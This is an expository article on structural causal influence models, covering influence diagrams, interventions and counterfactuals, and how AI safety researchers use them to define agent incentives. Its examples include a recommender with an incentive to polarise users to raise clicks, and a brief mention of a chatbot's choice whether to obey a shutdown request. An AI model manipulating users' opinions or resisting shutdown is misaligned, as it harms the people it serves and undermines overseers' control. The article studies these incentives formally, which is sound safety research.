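# Structural causal influence models and the counterfactual definition of incentives

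## What do influence diagrams and causal models each describe?

A structural causal influence model is a mathematical description of an agent facing a decision, detailed enough to work out what the agent would have done, and what would have resulted, had some part of its situation been different. Researchers in AI safety use such models to define incentives precisely. For example, *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) considers an algorithm that recommends posts to a user and is scored on clicks. Its designers want it to fit the posts to the user's interests, but not to polarise the user so that clicks become easier to predict. Whether the algorithm has an incentive to polarise the user depends on how posts, opinions and clicks affect one another, which a model can specify.

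A structural causal influence model combines two older tools. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to show what a decision-maker knows, controls and wants. Structural causal models grew out of work on causation in economics, statistics and computer science, and specify how each variable in a system depends on its causes.

### The influence diagram

Influence diagrams and causal models both start from a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of nodes with arrows between some of them and no path along the arrows from any node back to itself. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B. The descendants of A are all the nodes one can reach from A by following the arrows.

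An influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph with three kinds of nodes. Chance nodes represent facts about the world that the agent does not choose, decision nodes represent its choices, and utility nodes represent the quantities it tries to maximize. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value of the parent node when it chooses, so a decision's parents are also called observations.

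For example, a simple recommender chooses a post for a user whose taste *T* is equally likely to be politics or sport. The recommender cannot observe the taste, but it does observe the user's history *H*, the topic of the last click, which matches the taste 80% of the time. It then makes its decision *D*, to show a post on politics or sport. The user clicks exactly when the post matches the taste, and the utility *U* is 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise. The arrows are *T* → *H*, *H* → *D*, *D* → *U* and *T* → *U*.

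The diagram specifies everything except how the recommender chooses. A policy specifies that choice as a function from the agent's observations to a decision, possibly using the agent's own randomness. Given a policy, every variable has a probability distribution, and the policy's expected utility is the average of *U*, or of the sum of the utility nodes if there are several. "Always show politics" has an expected utility of 0.5. "Show the topic of the last click" has an expected utility of 0.8, and no policy does better, because the matching topic is right four times in five whatever the history is. An optimal policy is one with the highest attainable expected utility.

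### Reading independence off the graph

The arrows also limit which variables can carry information about which others. The rule for finding these limits is d-separation (the *d* stands for "directional"). Two nodes are d-separated if knowing some further nodes blocks every path between them, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. Only three patterns of arrows can occur along a path, and the recommender contains all three.

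In the chain *T* → *H* → *D*, taste (*T*) is correlated with the post (*D*) because taste shapes history (*H*), and history shapes the choice of post. But someone who already knows the history learns nothing more about the post by learning the taste, so knowing the middle node blocks a chain.

*H* ← *T* → *U* is a fork. For a given post, history helps to predict the click because both depend on taste. Knowing the middle node blocks a fork too, so a forecaster who knows the taste learns nothing more about the click from the history.

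*D* → *U* ← *T* is a collider, which follows the opposite rule: it blocks a path unless the middle node or one of its descendants is known. For example, if the recommender picks posts by tossing a coin, the post and the user's taste are independent. But once someone learns that the user clicked, the post is evidence of the user's taste, because a click on a political post indicates a taste for politics.

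A set of known nodes d-separates two variables when it blocks every path between them. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, state that the two variables are then independent given that set in every probability distribution that fits the graph. If the set does not d-separate them, they are dependent given the set in at least one such distribution. They may still be independent in others, because the influences along two paths can cancel exactly for particular numerical values, so the graph alone cannot establish that two variables are dependent. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, note that exact cancellations have probability zero if those values are drawn at random, though near-cancellations are much less rare.

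### Associations and interventions

A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph together with a probability distribution for each node given its parents. Multiplying these gives the joint distribution of all the variables:

$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_i P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i),$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the values of the parents of $V_i$. The recommender becomes a Bayesian network as soon as it has a policy π, with joint distribution $P(t)\,P(h\mid t)\,\pi(d\mid h)\,P(u\mid d,t)$. From this one can compute how likely anything is given that one has observed anything else. What one cannot do is treat the arrows as causes. As Wang and colleagues point out, A → B → C and A ← B → C imply exactly the same independences, so a Bayesian network with either graph may fit the same data equally well, although A causes B in one drawing and B causes A in the other.

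A causal Bayesian network is a Bayesian network whose arrows point from cause to effect. This lets one predict the effects of interventions, in which someone changes a variable from outside the system. The simplest kind is a hard intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), which fixes *X* at the value *x* regardless of its usual causes. On the graph, one removes every arrow into *X*. In the formula for the joint distribution, one deletes the factor for *X*, sets *X* to *x* wherever it still appears, and leaves every other factor unchanged. This assumes that the intervention does not alter the other factors. The assumption can fail if, for example, giving a patient a drug also changes how the patient behaves or reports symptoms in ways the model omits.

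*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a small example in which the treatment that looks better from observation is worse under intervention. A clinic has two treatments, here called A and B. Patients' ages are rescaled and spread evenly from 0 to 1. The doctors give B to everyone below 0.8 and A to the rest. Patients on A recover if their age is below 0.4. The cut-off for B is slightly lower, taken here as 0.3. Age therefore affects both treatment and recovery, and treatment also affects recovery.

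An observer who only watches the clinic sees nobody on treatment A recover, since only patients above 0.8 receive it. Of those on treatment B, 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, recover, so B looks far better. If we cut the arrow from age to treatment and give everyone the same treatment, 40% recover with A and 30% with B. A is better overall, but it looks worse in the clinic because the doctors reserve it for the oldest patients.

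### Functions and noise

A causal Bayesian network gives the recovery rate under each treatment, but it cannot express whether a particular patient who failed to recover on B would have recovered on A, because that question concerns the same person under two treatments. Expressing it requires a structural causal model (SCM), which replaces each node's probabilities with a deterministic function and moves all the randomness into separate inputs.

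In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, an SCM is a tuple $\langle \mathcal{E}, V, F, P\rangle$. $V$ is the set of endogenous variables, which are explained within the model. $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of exogenous variables, or noise, which stand for whatever is left out of the model. $F$ contains one function for each endogenous variable, which computes its value from its parents and its noise, and $P$ is a probability distribution over the noise. Given a setting ε of all the noise, the functions determine the value of every endogenous variable.

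The clinic becomes an SCM with two endogenous variables if age plays the part of the noise:

- treatment *X* = B if ε < 0.8, and A otherwise;
- recovery *Y* = 1 if *X* = A and ε < 0.4, or if *X* = B and ε < 0.3, and *Y* = 0 otherwise.

Here the noise variable, age, is an input to both functions, which some definitions allow. Everitt and colleagues require a separate, independent noise term for each endogenous variable, so under their definition $V$ would have to include age as well as treatment and recovery. The calculations give the same results under either definition.

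An intervention do(*X* = *x*) turns a model $M$ into a submodel $M_x$: the constant *x* replaces the function for *X*, while the other functions and the distribution of the noise stay as they were. (A soft intervention puts in a different function instead of a constant, such as a new prescribing rule. In a structural causal influence model the agent does something similar when it picks a policy, since the decision has no function until then.) The potential response $Y_x(\varepsilon)$ is the value that *Y* takes in the submodel when the noise is ε. For a patient of age 0.35, $Y_A(0.35)=1$ and $Y_B(0.35)=0$: this patient recovers on A and not on B. The probability of an outcome under an intervention is then the total probability of the noise settings that lead to it,

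$$P(Y=y \mid \mathrm{do}(X=x)) = \sum_{\varepsilon:\,Y_x(\varepsilon)=y} P(\varepsilon),$$

with an integral in place of the sum when the noise is continuous, as age is.

### One counterfactual, worked through

A patient received treatment B and did not recover. The standard procedure for determining whether she would have recovered on treatment A has three steps, called abduction, action and prediction.

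1. Infer the noise from what happened. She received B, so her age is below 0.8. She did not recover on B, so her age is at least 0.3. It lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8, with every value equally likely.
2. Change the function. Replace the doctors' rule by the constant *X* = A.
3. Recompute. On A she recovers if her age is below 0.4. Of the range from 0.3 to 0.8, which is 0.5 wide, a stretch of 0.1 qualifies, so the probability is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

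The intervention do(*X* = A) gave a recovery rate of 0.4 in the same model, with the same treatment and recovery function. It differs from the counterfactual only in how it handles the noise. The intervention averages $Y_A(\varepsilon)$ over the ages of all patients in the clinic, whereas the counterfactual concerns one patient, whose age is the same whether she takes A or B. Her exact age is unknown, so the counterfactual answer is still a probability. But she did not recover on B, so she is not among the youngest patients, who make up three quarters of those A would cure.

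Wang and colleagues borrow a starker example from a textbook. Someone offers you 10,000 dollars if you correctly call a coin toss, and you call heads and lose. Intervening on your call doesn't change your expected winnings, because either call wins half the time. But since you lost by calling heads, the coin must have landed tails, and you would have won the 10,000 dollars if you had called tails on that same toss.

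Counterfactuals can also overturn a conclusion drawn from averages. *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes a drug that saves some patients with a natural resistance to a disease and kills some without that resistance. If everybody took the drug, 25% would survive; if nobody did, 40% would. These two rates alone seem to justify a ban, but nobody could tell from them that the doctors had been withholding the drug from the right people. Of the patients who went without it and died, only about 2% would have lived had they taken it, and of those who went without it and survived, roughly 89% would have died on it.

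Such answers require one to supply the functions. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in an introductory post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, call the need for deterministic relationships the main drawback of SCMs, because in practice these are often hard to establish. In the clinic example, a tenth of the patients, those aged between 0.3 and 0.4, would recover on A and fail on B. A trial gives each patient only one treatment, so it never shows both responses in the same person, and two SCMs can predict the same result for every trial but differ about that tenth. Going the other way is easy, since averaging out the noise in an SCM with independent noise terms gives a causal Bayesian network, which is also a Bayesian network.

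### The causal hierarchy

The computer scientist Judea Pearl ranked causal questions by the kind of model needed to answer them. Questions about associations rank lowest and need only a Bayesian network. For example, how likely is a click, given that the recommender showed this user a political post? Questions about interventions come next and need a causal Bayesian network. For example, how likely would a click be if an engineer forced the recommender to show a political post, whatever the user's history? Questions about counterfactuals rank highest and in general need a structural causal model. For example, if this user saw a political post and clicked, would she still have clicked if the post had been about sport?

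## How were causes first added to influence diagrams?

Decision analysts introduced influence diagrams in the mid-1970s, without causal arrows. The founding paper, Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams*, dates from around 1980 and was republished in 2005. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy call the diagrams a de facto standard for Bayesian decision problems in *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*. In the original diagrams, an arrow into a decision showed what the agent observes, but an arrow into a chance node meant only that one variable helps to predict another.

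To draw the arrows between chance nodes, an analyst lists the variables in some order and gives each one, as parents, the earlier variables a forecaster would need to predict it. A different order can give different arrows. In the recommender example, starting from taste gives *T* → *H* and starting from history gives *H* → *T*, and both diagrams are correct. Smith (1989), in *Influence Diagrams for Statistical Modelling*, made this reading precise by treating the graph as a set of conditional independence statements. Howard came to prefer the word "relevance" to "influence", according to the *Handbook of Decision Analysis*.

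An influence diagram represents the effects of decisions on their descendants because, as Carey (2024) points out in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, its probabilities describe what happens if the agent adopts a given policy. It does not represent the effects of changing any other variable.

### Defining causes through decisions

Heckerman and Shachter wrote in *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994) that decision analysts had avoided talking about causes largely because nobody had defined them precisely. They proposed a definition and developed it further in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995).

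They start from the statistician Leonard Savage's account of choice, in which the state of the world and the decision-maker's act together determine the consequence. The decision-maker is uncertain about the consequence of an act only because she does not know the state. For a smoker deciding whether to quit, the state determines both whether she would get cancer if she continued and whether she would if she quit. Nobody can observe the whole state, since she can only do one or the other. The state plays the same role as a setting of the noise in a structural causal model.

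A variable is unresponsive to a decision if, in every state the decision-maker considers possible, it takes the same value whatever she chooses. This is stronger than probabilistic independence. In the earlier example of calling a coin toss, winning is independent of your call, so an influence diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the call to winning. But winning is responsive to your call, because on any given toss, changing your call changes whether you win.

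So far only decisions can have effects. To let chance variables be causes as well, Heckerman and Shachter add a limited version of the condition. Consider a physician who recommends for or against a drug. The patient either takes it or doesn't, and either recovers or doesn't. Recovery is responsive to the recommendation, because some patients follow advice. But if a patient would do the same thing about the drug under either recommendation, it is reasonable to assume that her recovery would also come out the same. Recovery is then unresponsive to the recommendation "in states limited by" taking the drug. In general, *X* is unresponsive to *D* in states limited by *Y* if, for every possible state *S* and any two choices $d_1$ and $d_2$,

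$$Y[S,d_1]=Y[S,d_2]\;\Rightarrow\; X[S,d_1]=X[S,d_2],$$

where $X[S,d]$ is the value of *X* in state *S* under choice *d*. A set of variables causes *X*, relative to *D*, if it satisfies this condition in the role of *Y* and would stop doing so if one removed any member. Taking the drug is therefore a cause of recovery.

An ordinary influence diagram can obscure this. Suppose a gene affects both how patients react to the recommendation and how their bodies react to the drug. Taking the drug is then a collider between the recommendation and the gene, so among patients who took it, the recommendation is associated with the gene and hence with recovery. A diagram that omits the gene therefore needs an arrow from recommendation to recovery, even though the recommendation affects recovery only through the drug.

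The gene is not a cause of anything relative to the recommendation, because no recommendation changes it. It counts as a cause only relative to a decision that could change it, such as gene therapy. Heckerman and Shachter regard this as a gain in precision, and *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* adds the practical benefit that people can make a decision without first settling whether every correlation in the problem is causal. This is reasonable for the person deciding, who doesn't need to know the causes of things she can't affect. The framework is less helpful to someone studying her from outside who may want to know what her choice depends on, since it gives decisions no causes on the grounds that they are under the decision-maker's control.

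### Mapping variables and canonical form

Heckerman and Shachter then move the uncertainty out of the responsive variables and into mapping variables, which describe how one variable depends on others. For the physician, the mapping variable *t*(*r*) describes how taking the drug (*t*) depends on the recommendation (*r*), and it has four possible values. The shares in this table are illustrative.

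| Type of patient | If the physician recommends the drug | If the physician advises against it | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | takes it | does not | 60% |
| Defier | does not | takes it | 10% |
| Always taker | takes it | takes it | 10% |
| Never taker | does not | does not | 20% |

The patient's type and the recommendation together determine whether she takes the drug. The recommendation doesn't change her type, so the mapping variable is unresponsive. Heckerman and Shachter identify it with the noise term in Judea Pearl's structural models.

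Mapping variables require more information than ordinary probabilities. With these shares, 70% of patients take the drug if the physician recommends it and 20% if the physician advises against it. An ordinary influence diagram needs only those two rates. The mapping variable needs three of the four shares (the fourth follows because they sum to 100%). The two rates don't determine the shares, since 50% compliers, no defiers, 20% always takers and 30% never takers would give the same rates. In general, if a variable has *c* values and its causes have *a* joint settings, the mapping variable can have as many as $c^a$ values. Independence assumptions can reduce the amount of extra information needed, sometimes to zero.

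An influence diagram is in canonical form if every chance variable that is responsive to the decisions is a descendant of a decision, and every chance variable that is a descendant of a decision is a deterministic function of its parents. One can put any decision problem into this form by adding a mapping variable for each responsive variable.

The decision analyst Ronald Howard devised the original version, the Howard canonical form, to calculate the value of information. This is how much better a decision-maker would do on average by learning something before choosing. Before deciding whether to quit, a smoker can't learn whether she will get cancer, because that may depend on her decision. But she could learn something about the mapping variable from smoking to cancer, for example by testing how susceptible her lung tissue is to smoke. The value of knowing that variable exactly is the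 most she should pay for any such test.

Howard's version allows mappings only from decisions, while Heckerman and Shachter also allow mappings from chance variables. One such mapping is *c*(*t*), which describes how recovery depends on taking the drug. If a patient would take the drug whatever the physician advises, the states of the world don't specify whether that patient would recover without it. The mapping variable is therefore well defined only if the problem includes a decision that can set whether a patient takes the drug.

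Canonical form also supports counterfactuals. The analyst makes a second copy of the decisions and of everything responsive to them, while both copies share the mapping variables and other unresponsive variables. The facts go into the first copy and the hypothetical choice into the second. For example, if the physician recommended the drug and the patient took it, the analyst can calculate the probability that she would have taken it against advice. She must be a complier or an always taker, and only an always taker would have taken it against advice, so with the shares in the table the probability is 10/70, or about 14%. With the alternative shares it is 20/70, or about 29%, although both sets of shares predict the same behaviour under each recommendation. Heckerman and Shachter rely on the decision-maker to supply such details. They report that decision-makers are comfortable answering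 the simpler questions about whether a variable would change, but this comfort is weak evidence that the answers are right.

### What canonical form leaves out

Canonical form doesn't require functions for variables upstream of the decision, so it can leave the causal direction between them unsettled. In the recommender diagram, the only chance or utility variable responsive to the decision is the click. The click is already a deterministic function of the post and the user's taste, so the diagram is in canonical form. It would still be in canonical form if the arrow *T* → *H* were reversed to *H* → *T*.

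Suppose the recommender shows a political post to a user who likes politics. Would it have shown a different post if the user had liked sport? With *T* → *H*, a different taste could have led to a different history and so to a different post, but with *H* → *T*, changing the taste leaves the history and the post as they were. Even if *T* → *H* is known to be the causal direction, the 80% match between taste and history doesn't determine whether this particular user's history would have changed. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider canonical form inadequate for defining an agent's incentive to respond to something in its environment, because it supports counterfactual reasoning only downstream of decisions.

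One can close the gap by adding, for each chance variable, a decision that can set it directly. Every variable is then responsive to some decision and needs its own mapping variable. Heckerman and Shachter prove that canonical form can represent any of Pearl's structural models in this way, sometimes with fewer probabilities. In a version of the drug example that includes the gene, it requires 13, while Pearl's independent noise terms require 31. Everitt and colleagues also accept that adding these decisions makes the diagram fully causal. The gap remains when the diagram contains only the decisions the agent actually has, which is the natural way to draw an agent.

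### Same distributions, different incentives

Everitt and colleagues give two pairs of diagrams to show how this affects incentives. In each pair, only one diagram has the true causal structure, but both have the same joint distribution under every policy. Both also pass Heckerman and Shachter's 1994 test for a "causal influence diagram", a term Everitt and colleagues define more strictly. The test requires only that, in any given state of the world, changing the decisions cannot change a chance or utility variable without changing at least one of its parents. The repair story and numbers below are illustrative.

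**A missing edge.** An agent decides whether to repair a broken machine (*D* = 1) or leave it (*D* = 0). The machine runs (*X* = 1) exactly when the agent repairs it, so *X* = *D*. A running machine earns 3 and a repair costs 1, so the agent's utility is *U* = 3*X* − *D*. The true graph has the edges *D* → *X*, *D* → *U* and *X* → *U*.

Since *X* always equals *D*, utility always equals 2*D*. The rival diagram drops the edge *X* → *U* and uses *U* = 2*D*. In both diagrams, repairing gives a running machine and a utility of 2, and not repairing gives a broken machine and a utility of 0. But the rival diagram describes a different agent, whom a customer pays 3 for a repair visit whether or not the machine runs afterwards.

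If the agent pays for the repair but the machine stays broken, utility falls to −1 in the true diagram but stays at 2 in the rival. If the agent could start the machine directly, in the true diagram it would do so and skip the repair, earning 3 instead of 2. In the rival, it would gain nothing by starting the machine. Only the true diagram shows that the agent benefits from repairing the machine *because* the machine then runs.

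The 1994 test doesn't detect the difference because *D* is the only decision, so nothing else can vary while *D* stays fixed. Adding a decision that sets *X* directly would show that the rival is wrong, since utility could then change while *D*, its only parent in the rival, stayed the same.

**A reversed edge.** Now let *Y* = 1 if there is a power surge overnight, which happens half the time, and let *X* = 1 if the machine is broken. A surge breaks the machine, so *X* = *Y*. The agent inspects the machine before deciding whether to repair it. With the same earnings and cost as before, the optimal policy is to repair the machine exactly when it is broken. This yields 2 after a surge and 3 otherwise, an average of 2.5.

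The true diagram has *Y* → *X*. The rival has *X* → *Y*, as if breakdowns caused surges. In the rival's model, the machine breaks half the time and *Y* = *X*. Surges and breakdowns coincide in both models, and the decision affects neither event, so the joint distributions match and both diagrams pass the test.

Suppose there was a surge and the agent repaired the machine. In the true diagram, the machine would have been fine without the surge, and the agent would have left it alone. In the rival, the machine would still have been broken and the agent would still have repaired it. Preventing surges would raise average utility from 2.5 to 3 in the true diagram but would not change it in the rival.

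An experiment could show which diagram in either pair is right. For the reversed edge, one could block the surges and check whether the machine still breaks. So these examples show that the diagram needs causal arrows throughout, but not that it needs a deterministic function for every variable.

### Dawid's functional influence diagram

The statistician Philip Dawid had already described a diagram with such functions in 2002, calling it a functional influence diagram. As Everitt and colleagues describe it, each chance and utility variable has a function, the noise has a probability distribution, and the decision has no function until the agent selects one. The functions cover upstream variables too, so one can work out how a different taste would have changed the recommender's post. Everitt and colleagues treat this diagram as an informal precursor of the structural causal influence model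 and changed the name because "structural causal model" had become the more familiar term.

Dawid himself preferred to do without the functions. His approach needs only a very small extension of standard statistics, and he considered it philosophically and mathematically more straightforward than approaches that add potential responses or deterministic relationships (Dawid, 2014). The approach adds a node to the influence diagram for each intervention, with one setting for leaving the variable alone. Causal claims then become claims about conditional independence. For example, a machine's condition depends on whether someone blocks a surge if surges break machines, but not if breakdowns cause surges.

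Intervention nodes would therefore distinguish the diagrams in both pairs without any functions, though they would not settle counterfactual questions about a particular user's history.

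## What is a structural causal influence model?

A structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim") is a formal version of Dawid's functional influence diagram. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, introduced it, and Everitt and colleagues define it as a tuple $\mathcal{M}=\langle \mathcal{G},\mathcal{E},F,P\rangle$:

- $\mathcal{G}$ is a causal influence diagram (CID), an influence diagram in which every arrow shows a direct causal influence. Each variable has finitely many possible values, utilities are real numbers, and utility nodes have no children.
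- $\mathcal{E}$ contains one noise variable $\mathcal{E}^V$ for each node $V$, including the decisions.
- $F$ contains one function $f^V$ for each node except the decisions.
- $P$ is a probability distribution over the noise, under which all the noise variables are independent of one another.

The graph limits only what each function can take as input, so many SCIMs are compatible with the same graph. The rule that utility nodes have no children is a minor restriction. If clicks affect something later, the modeller can draw them as a chance node and add a utility node that copies their value.

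### A recommender that can polarise its users

The earlier recommender could only match posts to a user's taste. The following one can also change the user. It has four variables:

- *S* = 1 if the user is susceptible to polarisation, which is true of half of all users. The recommender cannot observe this.
- *D* = 1 if the recommender shows a polarising post, and 0 if it shows a neutral one.
- *O* = *D* × *S* is the user's opinion afterwards, where 1 means polarised.
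- *U* = 0.4 − 0.1*D* + 0.4*O* is the click rate, which the recommender tries to maximise.

The arrows are *S* → *O*, *D* → *O*, *D* → *U* and *O* → *U*. The numbers are illustrative, but Everitt and colleagues use the same arrows between posts, opinions and clicks in their example. Their example includes the differences between users in the noise for opinion, whereas this one gives susceptibility its own node. The noise for *S* is a fair coin. The functions for *O* and *U* don't depend on their noise, which the definition allows.

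A polarising post puts people off a little, but polarised users click much more:

| User | Neutral post (*D* = 0) | Polarising post (*D* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Not susceptible (*S* = 0) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Susceptible (*S* = 1) | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Showing the polarising post is therefore optimal, with an expected click rate of 0.5 against 0.4, even though it does worse with half the users. It would remain optimal as long as at least a quarter of users were susceptible.

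The function for *U* also gives a click rate of 0.8 when a polarised user sees a neutral post. No policy can produce this case, which would occur only if someone changed the user's opinion directly, but the function must include it so that such interventions have definite results.

### How a policy completes the model

For a given setting of the noise, a SCIM determines whether the user is susceptible, but not which post she sees, since *D* has no function. Nor does it determine her opinion or the click rate, which depend on the post. The missing function is the policy,

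$$\pi:\mathrm{dom}(\mathbf{Pa}^D\cup\{\mathcal{E}^D\})\to \mathrm{dom}(D),$$

where $\mathbf{Pa}^D$ stands for the agent's observations and "dom" for the set of possible values. Adding the policy to the other functions gives an ordinary structural causal model, $\mathcal{M}_\pi=\langle \mathcal{E},V,F\cup\{\pi\},P\rangle$, where $V$ is the set of all the nodes. As *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) points out, a policy and a setting of the noise together fix the value of every variable.

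Because the decision has no function of its own, a modeller can change what the agent observes without rewriting any functions. Adding the arrow *S* → *D*, for example, lets the recommender observe whether a user is susceptible. The best policy is then to show the polarising post only to susceptible users, which gives an expected click rate of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55.

### A counterfactual about one user

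Suppose the recommender showed a polarising post and the user became polarised. What would the click rate have been with the neutral post?

1. Infer the noise. Since *O* = *D* × *S*, and both *O* and *D* are 1, the user must be susceptible, so *S* = 1.
2. Replace the policy by the constant *D* = 0.
3. Recompute. Her opinion is now *O* = 0 × 1 = 0, so the click rate is *U* = 0.4.

With the neutral post, this user's click rate would have been 0.4 instead of 0.7, so the polarising post raised it by 0.3, three times the average gain of 0.1. If she had seen the polarising post and not become polarised, she could not be susceptible, and the neutral post would have raised her click rate from 0.3 to 0.4. The average combines a gain for susceptible users with a loss for the others.

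### Counterfactuals depend on the policy

That answer did not depend on the policy, because the intervention replaced it. Everitt and colleagues note in a proof that the policy is irrelevant in such cases, although obtaining a structural causal model formally requires choosing one. The policy matters when the intervention changes something else.

Suppose the recommender can observe *S* and could follow either of two policies. An indiscriminate policy shows everyone the polarising post, while a selective policy shows it only to susceptible users. Under either policy, a susceptible user sees the polarising post, becomes polarised and clicks at a rate of 0.7. If she had not been susceptible, her click rate would have depended on the policy. Under the indiscriminate policy, she would still have seen the polarising post and would have clicked at a rate of 0.3. Under the selective policy, she would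 have seen the neutral post and clicked at a rate of 0.4. Everything that actually happened to her is the same in both cases, as are all the functions of the SCIM.

A policy also affects what we can infer from a decision. If the selective policy shows someone the neutral post, we know she is not susceptible, so her click rate with the polarising post would have been 0.3. If the policy is to show everyone the neutral post, we learn nothing about her from the decision, and her expected click rate with the polarising post is 0.5.

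A counterfactual about an agent is therefore incomplete without a specified policy. Everitt and colleagues define an agent's incentives by what holds under *every* optimal policy, so the incentives don't depend on which one the agent adopts.

### Independent noise

Because the noise variables are independent, two variables can be correlated only if the arrows connect them. Suppose a user's mood affects both how she forms opinions and how readily she clicks. If the modeller leaves mood out, it becomes part of the noise for *O* and for *U*, so those noise variables are no longer independent. The modeller must draw mood as a chance node with arrows to *O* and *U*, even if nobody can observe it.

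Other authors leave hidden common causes off the graph. *Two Layers of Instability in Causal Estimation* (2026), for example, draws a two-headed arrow between two variables whose functions share a hidden input. This is convenient when one suspects a common cause but can't say what it is. Drawing every common cause takes more knowledge, but it lets one read independences off the graph by ordinary d-separation, which Everitt and colleagues need for their proofs.

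Independence also ensures that the arrows into a decision show everything the agent knows. If the decision's noise were correlated with *S*, the recommender could use that noise to guess who is susceptible. If the correlation were perfect, it could follow the selective policy and reach a click rate of 0.55, even though the graph has no arrow from *S* to *D*.

### The policy's own noise

Everitt and colleagues give the decision a noise variable so that the agent can randomise. Two policies can therefore choose each decision with the same probabilities and still differ counterfactually.

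For example, suppose again that the recommender can observe *S*, and that the decision's noise is a fair coin flip. One policy shows the polarising post on heads and the neutral post on tails. Another does the same for users who are not susceptible, but swaps heads and tails for those who are. Under either policy, every user has a 50% chance of seeing the polarising post, and the expected click rate is 0.45. But if we change a user's susceptibility and keep the same coin flip, the post always changes under the second policy and never under the first. Only the second policy responds to susceptibility, though no amount of data on users and the posts they saw could distinguish the two.

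This is less of a problem for software than it sounds, because an engineer can read how the program uses its random numbers or rerun it with the same ones. It is harder to see how to resolve it for a person.

Requiring deterministic policies avoids the ambiguity, because a deterministic policy is fully specified by its decision for each observation. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) do this and give decisions no noise, on the grounds that randomised policies would complicate their analysis unnecessarily. The agent loses no expected utility, because a randomised policy's expected utility is an average over those of deterministic policies and so can't exceed the highest of them.

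### Finite domains

With finitely many variables and values, there are finitely many deterministic policies, so one of them must be optimal. Otherwise there may be no optimal policy. For example, if an agent can name any number below 1 and receives that number as its utility, it could always have named a higher one.

Requiring the noise variables to be finite as well loses no further generality, because each one needs at most one value for each way its node could depend on its parents, like the mapping variables of Heckerman and Shachter.

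The restriction means one has to round quantities such as money and time. Structural causal models in general don't require rounding. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) defines them for real-valued variables too, with some extra measure theory.

### Several decisions

The definition of a SCIM allows any number of decisions, but Everitt and colleagues restrict their incentive definitions and theorems to one. They point out that one decision is enough for supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict labels from examples, and for choosing a policy in a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts over many steps. In the second case, the decision is the choice of an entire policy, and the agent's individual actions become chance nodes.

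Alternatively, one can fix the policies of all later decisions, an approach that Everitt and colleagues attribute to earlier work by Shachter. This gives each later decision a function, which makes it a chance node, and leaves only the first decision open. The results can depend heavily on the policies chosen.

Suppose the recommender shows two posts in a row, and only the first can change the user's opinion. The first post gets a click rate of 0.4 if it is neutral and 0.3 if it is polarising. A neutral second post gets 0.4. A polarising second post gets 0.7 from a polarised user and 0.3 from anyone else. The recommender can observe the user's opinion before choosing the second post.

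If the second post is always neutral, a neutral first post gives a total of 0.8 and a polarising one gives 0.7, so the recommender has no reason to polarise anyone. If the policy is instead to show a polarising second post only to polarised users, a neutral first post still gives 0.8, but a polarising one gives 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.85. The recommender has a reason to polarise users only because it will exploit their opinions later.

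The natural choice is to fix the best later policy. In this example, one can find that policy without knowing how the recommender picks the first post, because the recommender sees the user's opinion when picking the second. If it saw neither her opinion nor its own first post, the best second post would depend on the first policy, and one would have to work out the two policies together.

Carey and Everitt leave several decisions unspecified in their model. They consider a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The bot first decides how to shape the conversation, and later decides whether to obey if the person asks it to shut down. They define properties of the bot's whole policy rather than incentives. For example, the bot is obedient if it would be certain to shut down under an intervention that makes the person request it.

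### Known and fixed structure

To draw the graph, one must know which variables directly affect which others and which do not. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) notes that a missing arrow is an assumption of no direct causal influence. The recommender's graph has no arrow from *S* to *U*, so susceptible users click more only when they become polarised. If they also clicked more on everything else, both the graph and the counterfactual click rate of 0.4 would be wrong.

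Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this requirement but argue that the causal relationships often follow from how designers build the agent and its objective. This is truer of some arrows than others. Engineers know that a recommender's reward depends on clicks because they wrote the reward function. But whether posts change people's opinions is an empirical question, and the concern about polarisation depends on the answer.

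Causal relationships that change over time are also hard to represent in a causal diagram, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. If users learn to recognise polarising posts and stop reacting to them, the function for opinion is no longer *D* × *S*. A modeller can add a node for whether users have learned this and let opinion depend on it, but only if they anticipate the change.

### Decisions that repeat over time

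Hammond and colleagues' structural causal games extend SCIMs to several agents. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) models a single agent whose decisions can recur.

The starting point is a model of one period, the structural causal decision model. It can limit which decisions are available, so that a consumer cannot spend more than she has, and it is designed to work well with continuous quantities. It can also have root variables, which have neither a function nor a probability distribution. Their values come from outside the model, possibly from another model. For example, a model of how much a consumer saves this year might supply the value of the root variable for her wealth in a model of next year.

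Joining models in this way can make it easier to find the best policy. If each of two models has 100 possible policies, a naive search covers 10,000 combinations. If the variables linking them have 5 possible values in total, solving the later model for each value and then solving the earlier one takes about 5 × 100 + 100 = 600 steps. Benthall and Lujan prove that this still finds the best policy if the linking variables are d-separated from later utility by the later decisions and what the agent observes when making them. In the example with two posts, the user's opinion links the stages, so the condition holds only if the recommender can observe that opinion, which real recommenders usually have to guess.

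A structural causal decision *process* repeats such a model, and the results of each period supply the root variables of the next. One variable is the discount factor, which determines how much the agent values future utility and can change from period to period.

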